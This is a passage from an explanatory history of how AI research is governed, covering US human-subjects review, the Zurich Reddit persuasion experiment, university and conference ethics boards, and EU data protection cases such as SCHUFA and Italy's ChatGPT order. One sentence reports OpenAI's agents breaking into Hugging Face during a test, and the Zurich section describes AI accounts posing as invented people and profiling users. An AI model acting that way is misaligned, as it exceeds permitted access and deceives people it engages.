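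The committee was equally worried about what boards may weigh. Under §111(a)(2), a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks. SACHRP thought most boards would read this as ruling out harm to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. Suppose the income model underestimates the incomes of people from one ethnic group, so the lender refuses more of them. A board member who foresaw this would probably have to leave it out of the vote. The board may, however, count the importance of the knowledge to everyone as a benefit. SACHRP pointed out that this asymmetry favors AI research, because its most important harms fall on groups.

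There is a decent case for the bar, because without it a board could block a study of unemployment benefits over what politicians might do with the results, and board members have no special competence to predict politics. The Belmont Report left the longer-term risks of new knowledge to "the larger society". That division makes sense for a finding that has to pass through many other people's decisions before it affects anyone, but less sense for a trained model, which a lender can start using the day the team releases it. A narrower rule could let boards consider the foreseeable uses of any system the researchers build, while still keeping public policy out of their review.

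The committee had a precedent for harm to groups. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists at Arizona State University later used the samples to study other subjects, including schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Removing names would not have resolved the tribe's objection, which was to what the scientists were learning about it as a people. Tribal nations can adapt the Common Rule to their own communities because they are sovereign. Most groups that a model might harm have no such power, so SACHRP wanted HHS to create ways to hear from them and to weigh group harms when it decides which AI projects to fund.

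### What the department has done since

The revised rule already contained a partial remedy in §102(e)(7), which requires the agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable within a year, and then at least every four years. They must also publish a list of techniques that turn anonymous data into identifiable data. In October 2022 SACHRP approved a second version of its advice, in which it called the re-examination "overdue". The Congressional Research Service overview of April 2026 describes the duty but does not report that anyone has carried it out. It still treats as open whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use their private information to develop AI.

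The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees review boards, held a workshop in 2024 on AI in human research, where speakers were invited to discuss bias, privacy and the definitions in the Common Rule. According to OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), Jeffery Smith, an HHS official who works on health technology, said that some existing policies have more "stretch" than people think and that others would have to change. OHRP's *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024) lists three items, none of which concerns AI.

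Since then the department has lost most of the people who might have acted on the advice. HHS terminated SACHRP on 31 March 2025, one of 77 advisory boards it disbanded that year, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The campaign group Public Citizen says the cuts left OHRP with about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost the job in July 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote wanted to deregulate based on evidence, and had persuaded the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to test whether parts of the 2018 revision worked. Even the projects Klote described there were about consent forms, clinical trials and paperwork, not training data.

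HHS now plans to revise the rule again, but it had not published the proposal by 20 September 2026. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists wider exemptions for some low-risk research among the changes under consideration. Because boards tend to class work on stored data as low risk, wider exemptions would probably take still more AI research out of review. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article strongly opposed to the plan, quotes a later notice in which the department argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". SACHRP might well have agreed with that criticism, but it wanted the definitions to cover more.

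### Companies that pay for their own research

Under §101(a), the Common Rule covers only research with a federal connection. If a company copies the same five million photographs with its own money, the rule doesn't apply, regardless of whether the copying counts as research or the photographs count as private. Companies train most of the largest models, so SACHRP's proposals would have addressed only part of the problem even if HHS had adopted them all.

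The best-known case was a Facebook experiment that did not involve training data. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users. It hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word in a thousand, but it suggested that moods can spread through a network without people meeting in person.

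The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, with one author from Facebook and two from Cornell University. Few of the users had known about it, and many people were angry. It would clearly have counted as human-subjects research under the Common Rule, since §102(e)(2) treats manipulating a person's environment for research as an intervention. But Facebook had run the experiment itself, and Cornell's board decided that it had nothing to review because the university's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal's editor later published an expression of concern, which noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. Facebook answered that everyone had accepted its data policy on signing up.

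Some bioethicists defended the experiment. Michelle Meyer argued that an IRB could properly have approved a version of it without full consent, and that it was odd to object to a company studying the effects of its feed when it was free to change the feed for profit without studying them. This is a fair defense of the experiment's risk, which was small, but a weaker defense of the procedure, which didn't require anyone independent to agree that the risk was small. Facebook set up an internal review process that autumn, and other companies and universities have since built their own boards to fill this gap in oversight.

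There are a few legal ways to extend the Common Rule beyond federally funded research. A 2002 Maryland law applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it, although two law professors failed to persuade the state to use the law against Facebook. Universities could also tick a box on a federal form to promise that they would apply the Common Rule to all their research on people. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) announced a plan to remove the box to simplify the form. Universities could still follow the same policy, but they would no longer be promising the government that they would.

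### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point, called a delta, to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and nobody on the forum knew that language models had written them. Different accounts posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

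For some of the comments, a separate model read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to that person. The model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In the researchers' draft results, the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It considered the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling participants, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments. They could do this because the committee's assessments are recommendations and researchers are responsible for their own projects, as the university later explained.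 Swiss law requires an ethics committee's approval for research on diseases and on the human body, but not for a study of persuasion.

The moderators learned of the experiment only in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. They told the forum on 26 April and complained to the university. They also alleged that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. According to the moderators, the university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and would not stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would take legal steps. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university promised an investigation, and the committee said it would review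 such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The researchers defended the study by arguing that people with worse motives will use AI to persuade strangers online, so society needs to know how well it works, and that nobody can test this in a real forum if every comment carries a warning. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the question was important enough to justify doing so. They also said that a person had checked each comment before it was posted.

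Critics replied that the researchers could have studied this without deceiving anyone. OpenAI had already tested its models on posts from the same forum by showing the replies to paid evaluators. That is a weaker test, because paid evaluators are not defending opinions of their own, so the researchers were probably right that only a field experiment could answer their exact question. But this justifies only hiding that a model wrote a comment, not inventing a rape survivor or profiling people who had come to discuss something else. The critics also doubted the results, because the researchers could not rule out that the accounts awarding deltas were bots too.

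If a US university had run the experiment with federal money, its review board would have had real power over it. Replying to people counts as an interaction under §102(e)(3). The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments in §104(d)(3) would not have applied, because it requires people to agree in advance. The board could have made the committee's three pieces of advice conditions of approval under §109(a), and the switch to personalised arguments would have needed a new decision. Even so, the board might have let the study go ahead with the worst personas removed. A board can waive consent when a study carries minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers would have claimed all three.

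### What carried over

Human-subjects review carried over into AI governance for studies in which researchers do something to people. A trial of the insulin chatbot goes through the same steps as a trial of a drug. Companies that test medical AI on patients can't avoid review by refusing federal money, because the Food and Drug Administration has its own consent and review rules for the products it regulates, whoever pays for the study. Boards have needed only modest additions. In January 2026, for instance, Rutgers University released a guide to help researchers explain their use of AI to participants and prepare applications that its board can review consistently, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026).

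Human-subjects review did not carry over to training data. A board protects the people whose information the researchers collect, but a model's mistakes mostly affect other people. If the lender used the income model to refuse an applicant, that applicant's photograph might well not be among the five million. Asking everyone in the dataset for consent, even if it were possible, would not help the applicant. Consent would still matter to people who object to such a use of their pictures, and European data protection law gives them some rights over that use, which American research review does not.

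## New review boards made for AI research

Since about 2009, computer scientists, universities, conferences and companies have created reviews of the long-range effects of research, which IRBs are not supposed to weigh. These reviews are based on the IRB's idea of outside review, but few can stop a study. Most can only withhold something the researcher wants, such as a grant or a place at a conference.

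### The Menlo Report

Security researchers encountered the limits of IRBs before most AI researchers did. To study a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, a researcher may have to join it. The researcher could then send a command that cleans the infected computers, whose owners never agreed to the experiment. Some IRBs approved such studies even when the work might have been illegal, while others forbade researchers to record any identifying details, which could ruin the study.

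In May 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held a workshop on the problem, and a working group of 15 people, mostly computer scientists and lawyers, met over the next 16 months to write guidelines. DHS's *Submission for Review and Comment* (2011) opened a draft to public comment that December. Dittrich and Kenneally (2012) edited the final version, *The Menlo Report*.

The Menlo Report adapted the three principles of the Belmont Report and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also widened the range of people researchers should consider. According to Bailey, Dittrich and colleagues (2012), in a magazine article with the same title, researchers should guard the interests of people whom a study affects without targeting them, such as the owners of the infected computers in the botnet example. Researchers should also consider network operators, the police and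 society at large.

Not everyone in the group accepted that network data was about people. Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, interviewed 11 of the 15 authors. One recalled colleagues who said they worked only with bytes, which the author thought was no better than a medical researcher saying "I'm just working with blood samples". But the medical model did not fit perfectly. Another author pointed out that, unlike cancer, criminals read security papers and change their behaviour in response. Such a paper may therefore put at risk people who had nothing to do with the study.

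The Menlo Report bound hardly anyone. DHS began turning it into a regulation by publishing the draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but received 16 comments and never finished the process. Researchers therefore don't have to submit anything under the report, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. Some authors regretted that DHS didn't finish, but another had opposed IRB review of everything because it would create a huge bureaucracy.

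The Menlo Report may have had more influence on conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Finn and Shilton list six security and network measurement conferences that added ethics requirements between 2009 and 2017, which one Menlo author called "a clear victory". The Internet Measurement Conference added the earliest requirement three years before the final report, so the report can't have caused it, although two of the report's authors sat on that conference's programme committee. Since 2019 the conference has directed people submitting papers to the Menlo Report.

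Finn and Shilton also noted that the working group had almost no ethicists, and no social scientists or members of the public. The researchers whose studies had caused the controversies did not take part, and some members thought their absence had kept the group from discussing the hardest questions.

Bailey and colleagues warned in 2012 about a "shortage of forcing functions", meaning that little would make researchers apply the principles. They did not know whether conferences or funders would be willing to require this.

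### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants to researchers across the university, agreed to withhold grant money until applicants had completed a new Ethics and Society Review (ESR). *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review worked in its first year.

Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies these principles. Stanford added this last part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

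HAI first judges the proposals on merit, then sends a faculty panel the ones it would like to fund. At least two panelists, from departments as varied as medicine and philosophy, read each proposal, write comments, and give a private score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, in writing or in a meeting. It can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

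If the team that wanted to estimate people's incomes from public photographs had applied to HAI, the ESR panel, unlike an IRB, could have asked whether the model underestimates the incomes of some ethnic groups and withheld the grant until the team had a plan to test for it. The panel could not have stopped the team from building the model with other funding. Bernstein and colleagues reasonably argue from this that the review does not threaten academic freedom, but it also means that a team can avoid the review by finding another funder.

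The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked for a response on 16 of them (39%), including all six large proposals and ten seed proposals. Three of the seed proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

In one successful review of a seed proposal, the applicants wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. They recognised that an oppressive employer could use it to watch staff but gave no concrete safeguards, so the panel sent their statement back. Their reply covered how they would protect the data but not what might happen once a company sold the sensor. They then promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper they published, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other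 researchers, but it doesn't bind an employer who buys the sensor.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is imprecise because there were so few answers, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

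The survey has other weaknesses, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. It had no comparison group and did not record the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few participants had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review, so the sample probably leans towards people who like such reviews. The researchers were also judging their own projects.

The effect looked smaller in the interviews. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and for two of them the change was significant. One team made privacy its leading research question. Six others expected an influence later, since their projects had barely started. The clearest evidence is in the panel's comments, which raised a new ethical issue on 26 of the 35 seed proposals. Outsiders evidently notice risks that researchers miss or leave out. Nobody has shown that the finished projects did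 less harm as a result.

The review still runs, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, a large US funder of research. Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers planning to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised someone could use their tool to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

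Applicants for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, due in August, again had to submit a statement, and the panel's recommendation was one of seven selection criteria. The institute expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. That is too little to train a leading model, so the panel reviews mostly small academic projects through this program.

Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring the scheme and that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model. There is little public evidence that another university has adopted it. The group behind the review urged the National Science Foundation to ask its applicants about possible harms too. If the foundation did so, researchers would find it much harder to avoid the question by changing funder.

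### Review at the conference door

Researchers who don't need a grant usually still want to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. Reviewers could not reject a paper over the statement alone, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

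Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues later collected the statements from all the papers accepted that year. They concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample and found that the statements differed in how specific they were and how certain authors were about the consequences. This is unsurprising, since authors had little guidance and faced almost no penalty for being vague. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

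Authors now submit the checklist with their paper, and ethics reviewers look at papers that raise concerns. The reviewers judge these papers against a code that, according to NeurIPS, covers research ethics and the work's broader effects on society and the environment. They report to the programme committee and suggest how the authors could reduce the risks. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, but the committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code. After past rejections, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

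Other conferences have borrowed from ACM's code of ethics. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, tells its reviewers to use the code as the basis for raising ethical concerns, so the code also affects authors who never joined ACM. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine learning conference, borrows from ACM's code less directly. It draws on the code of another conference, ICLR, which drew on an AI society's adaptation of ACM's.

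The main weakness of conference review is its timing. Bernstein and colleagues point out that it comes after researchers have chosen their data and built the model. If a paper is rejected, the researchers can still put it online the same day, along with the model.

### Company boards

Companies don't need grants or conferences to train models, so their review boards have only the power the company gives them. Google announced an external council on AI on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and give advice, which Google would have been free to ignore. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

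Microsoft's research arm has had more success with a board that resembles an IRB. It set up its Ethics Review Program in 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for the Stanford review. Researchers submit their studies, as they would at a university, but the reviewers also consider effects on communities and societies, so much more work needs review. The Common Rule doesn't require this review for research that Microsoft funds itself, so the company could narrow the programme's scope at any time, and management has the final say in any serious disagreement.

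OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. Under conditions Delaware's attorney general attached to the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model. Its members are directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so they are not complete outsiders, but they don't answer to the managers whose product they might block. Power over releases can't prevent accidents that happen earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

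### Ethics advice for governments

The ethics groups that advise European institutions on AI descend more from bioethics than from computer ethics. US bioethics grew out of research scandals such as Tuskegee, but the European Commission had a different problem in the early 1990s. It wanted to promote biotechnology, which many citizens distrusted and member states disagreed about. Germany, for example, was more hostile to some genetic engineering research than the UK. In 1991 the Commission appointed six advisers, including lawyers, philosophers and theologians, to give opinions on the ethics of biotechnology. A successor group took over in 1997 to cover all of science and technology, and issued a statement on AI in 2018. A separate expert group on AI published ethics guidelines for the Commission in 2019, based on a short list of principles much like those of medical ethics.

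This history helps explain why the groups advise on projects rather than approve or refuse them. Their opinions helped the Commission calm disputes over values that national governments normally settle for themselves. The 2019 guidelines show the limits of that role, because the public draft had a section on AI systems that nobody should build and the final version left it out. Computer ethics had some influence through individual members. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had written on the foundations of computer ethics in the 1990s, sat on the expert group and on Google's short-lived council. But the format, a small panel of experts applying a few principles, came from bioethics.

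The other ancestor is technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to help lawmakers decide how to respond. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, largely because the president had much better technical advice than Congress did. Committees requested studies, and a board of twelve members of Congress oversaw the work. The staff first tried to warn of a technology's side effects, but found that they could foresee these only in part and moved on to comparing policy options. The office produced hundreds of reports, but Congress did not have to follow them.

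In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to shrink Congress's own budget stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, and it closed. Several European parliaments had set up similar offices by then, and some still operate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now also assesses technology and expanded its team for this work in 2019. Congress has never restored a separate office dedicated to technology assessment.

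## Data protection law and its rule on automated decisions

A data protection authority is an independent public office that enforces rules on the use of personal data. It can order a company to stop breaking those rules, whereas ethics panels and technology assessors can only advise. Europe has had such authorities since the 1970s. France's 1978 data protection law limited decisions made by machines, and every major European data protection law since has included a similar rule. This rule is probably the closest the computer ethics era came to producing an AI law.

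### From records to decisions

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up a committee on the harm that could come from keeping records about people on computers. Most members felt no great urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. In 1973 HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* proposed a code of "fair information practice" with five principles:

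- Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People can find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People can stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People can correct a record about themselves.
- The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

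The principles cover the record behind a decision, not the decision. This works well in the case of the lender whose program refuses anyone earning under $40,000. If the file wrongly gives an income of $38,000 for an applicant who earns at least $40,000, correcting the file also corrects the decision. The committee wanted the code enforced through criminal penalties, lawsuits and court injunctions rather than by a new regulator. Congress adopted much of the code in the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies.

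France went further after a newspaper revealed a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identity number. In the version of the 1978 law that the Sénat adopted, no court could base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Other decision-makers, public or private, could use such a profile but could not base a decision on it alone. People could also contest the reasoning used against them, even if their file was accurate.

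According to a later French government bill at the Assemblée nationale, France largely helped to inspire the EU's data protection directive of 1995. Article 15 of that directive dropped the separate ban for courts and instead made its rule depend on how much the decision affected the person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, with its version of the rule in Article 22. France kept a stricter rule for its courts. *Amendement N° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) reworded that rule in the GDPR's vocabulary, so that no court decision could rest on profiling.

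| Text | What it restricts | Exceptions | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEW report, 1973 | Secret records and reuse for new purposes | Consent to reuse | To see and correct the record |
| French law, 1978 | Judging behaviour by an automated profile, in court at all and elsewhere as the sole basis | None in the article | To know and contest the information and the reasoning |
| Directive, Article 15, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects based solely on automated evaluation of the person | Contracts, or a law with safeguards | To know the logic and, in some cases, to put their point of view |
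| GDPR, Article 22, 2018 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on any automated processing | Contracts, a law with safeguards, or explicit consent | Review by a person, a chance to give their view and contest the decision, and meaningful information about the logic |

Since 1995 the rule has applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the French version had the same limit for decisions made outside the courts. A lender could therefore try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse".

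### The credit score and the clerk

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made that escape harder on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only the score and an outline of its method, and said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse, whose office dates from the 1970 statute, and sued when the commissioner declined to act.

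The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. They held that the agency itself makes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on its score when choosing whether to grant a loan. The referring court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain the score without knowing the method, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

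Suppose the lender with the learned model has a clerk make the final choice. The model scores 1,000 applications, and 300 fall below the cut-off. If the clerk spends a minute on each of those 300 and refuses 297, the lender draws strongly on the score, and Article 22 probably still covers the decision despite the clerk's signature. If the clerk instead reads the bank statements, approves 60 of the 300 and refuses 40 applicants who scored above the cut-off, the score looks more like one piece of evidence among several.

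The court set no percentage, and agreement alone doesn't show whether the clerk really reviewed the decision, because a careful clerk would often agree with a good model. Better evidence is what the clerk could see, how much time the clerk had, and whether the lender discouraged overrides. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

Under the ruling, a score is an automated decision if the customer follows it blindly but not if the customer treats it as a hint. This is awkward for the company that sells the score, which may not know how each customer uses it. The company can ask in its contracts, as the judges would presumably want.

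An applicant who wins under Article 22 gets a review of the decision, which doesn't guarantee a loan. The French right to contest the reasoning depended on there being some reasoning to contest, but the learned model has only weights. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice offered a practical substitute. The company must explain in plain terms how it used the person's data, and one way may be to say how different data would have changed the result. The applicant who earns $38,000 had a sum of −0.16, and approval required 0. If the model adds 0.02 for every extra $1,000 of income, another $8,000 would have been enough. For a large neural network, many different changes may have led to approval, and the lender can report the one that sounds best.

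### What an authority can do

If the lender operated in the EU, the applicant could take the refusal to a data protection authority, at no cost. A case usually goes through four stages:

1. **Complaint.** The authority must look into it and tell the applicant the outcome. It can also open a case without a complaint, for example after a newspaper story.
2. **Investigation.** The authority can demand documents, question the company and inspect its premises and data.
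3. **Order.** It can tell the company to explain the decision, correct or erase data, or stop using the data temporarily or for good.
4. **Fine.** For the most serious violations, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The company can challenge the result in court, and the applicant can go to court if the authority does nothing. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that only 1.3% of cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. It also reports that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018.

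Governments may not instruct data protection authorities, and the authorities don't need a new statute for each technology because the GDPR applies to personal data whether a company keeps it in a filing system, a database or a training set. France's authority, the CNIL, began work in December 1978, and its *1er rapport annuel* (1980) includes accounts of study trips to Sweden and the United States. The United States had no equivalent office when chatbots arrived because HEW's committee had preferred courts to a regulator.

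### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings, of which only the one about the age limit was specific to OpenAI's service. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on them, produced inaccurate information about them, and did not check whether users were at least 13.

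OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and offering to cooperate. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to get the ban lifted. They included a public notice about training, a way for people to object to the training even if they had never used ChatGPT, and an age gate. On 28 April, within a month of the emergency order, OpenAI reported that it had done these things, including adding an objection form, and ChatGPT returned.

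The Garante had less success in the later stages. It had also demanded a public information campaign, but it rejected the newspaper interview and advertisements OpenAI offered because OpenAI had not agreed them with it first. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), announced that December, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

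Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that handles personal data across the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority in the country of its main or only establishment. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy's authority, the Garante, had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI. The Garante passed the ongoing matters to the Irish authority and kept the violations it considered complete.

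On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless it already has a final decision. The judge added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it could decide who was allowed to investigate. The judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, several of which concerned training and transparency.

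Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take them up. In *Establish, Then Escape*, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland can act on everything that happened before February 2024. Their best example is the data breach. OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed on 23 March 2023, the day before its Irish subsidiary came into existence. They warn that other foreign companies could launch in Europe, then set up a subsidiary once investigations begin. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

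National authorities keep some powers under the ruling. Each can act against a company with no base in the EU, as the Garante did in 2025 when it fined Luka, the US maker of the Replika chatbot, €5 million. They can also issue temporary orders in an emergency. Both powers work best early, before the company has established itself in the EU.

### Training for no particular purpose

The ChatGPT case also showed where the old principles are hard to apply. HEW's third principle became the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, under which an organisation must collect data for a specified purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. A related rule, data minimisation, limits the organisation to the data that the purpose requires.

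Both rules suit the loan model fairly well. The lender's purpose is to predict repayment, and it can test whether an input helps. If accuracy stays at 90% without the applicant's postcode, the lender doesn't need the postcode. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such test, because it trains the model to write letters, debug code and do things nobody has thought of yet, and nearly any text might help with one of them. People who posted in a forum ten years ago didn't have these uses in mind.

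Authorities have applied the rules loosely instead of declaring such training illegal. The CNIL accepts a purpose that describes the type of model and what it can foreseeably do. OpenAI told the Garante that it reduced the personal data in its training material by excluding websites that hold a lot of it, avoiding the dark web and filtering some data later. These steps go some way towards minimisation by limiting obvious excess, but they don't show that the remaining personal data is necessary.

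The developer also needs a legal basis. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so companies rely on "legitimate interest". They must identify a lawful interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and check that people's rights don't outweigh it. The Garante told OpenAI to rely on either consent or legitimate interest, and OpenAI chose legitimate interest.

### Erasing a person from a model

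Europeans can ask an organisation to correct or erase their data. In a database this means finding a row and changing or deleting it. The lender with the learned model can do nearly as well by deleting one of its 100,000 old applications and refitting the forty weights, which takes a computer moments. Each weight shifts very slightly, though an applicant right at the cut-off might get a different answer.

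Deleting someone's posts from the training set does not change the weights of an existing large language model. Retraining the model can take weeks or months on thousands of chips, so no developer will do it for one request. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. Developers can also filter the output. In 2024 a public figure, with help from the campaign group noyb, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said that it could block answers containing the person's name, but could not block only the wrong date.

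The Garante's 2023 order had required OpenAI to correct false output about people or, if the technology didn't allow that, to erase the data. Erasure is easy in a database, but in a trained model it runs into the same difficulty as correction, because both mean changing weights that no one can match to a person. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered an email address and a form in the meantime.

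All this assumes that a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not, because it stores fragments of words and the numerical relations between them, not records, and because extracting training data usually takes an impractical amount of effort. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what they type into a chatbot and what it answers, but not over the model. A company that only stores a model would process no personal data, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

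The European Data Protection Board disagreed in December 2024, in an opinion that the Irish authority had requested. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In serious cases, an authority can order the developer to erase a model that fails the test.

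The board has the better argument about storage. A compressed photograph is also just numbers that look nothing like a face, but it still stores the face if someone can get it back, and models sometimes repeat training text word for word. Hamburg's position has a practical advantage, though, because it directs people to the output, where a mistake about them does harm and a company can do something about it.

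It is also hard to say when a likelihood is insignificant. Suppose a model reveals a real person's phone number once in every ten million answers. A laboratory that tries 10,000 prompts will almost certainly see none, but a service that gives a billion answers a day will reveal about 100 numbers a day. DLA Piper (2026) explains that under the CNIL's method, anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse the risk of re-identification, whatever the result. If they cannot show that they have removed the risk, the GDPR also applies to the companies that use the model.

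### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, alongside a companion proposal to delay parts of the AI Act. Three of its changes matter most for machine learning:

- **Legal basis.** A new Article 88c would say that developing or running an AI system can be a legitimate interest.
- **Personal data.** Information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. American research review has a similar limit.
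- **Automated decisions.** Article 22 would become a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. A company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so the lender would have less reason to employ the clerk.

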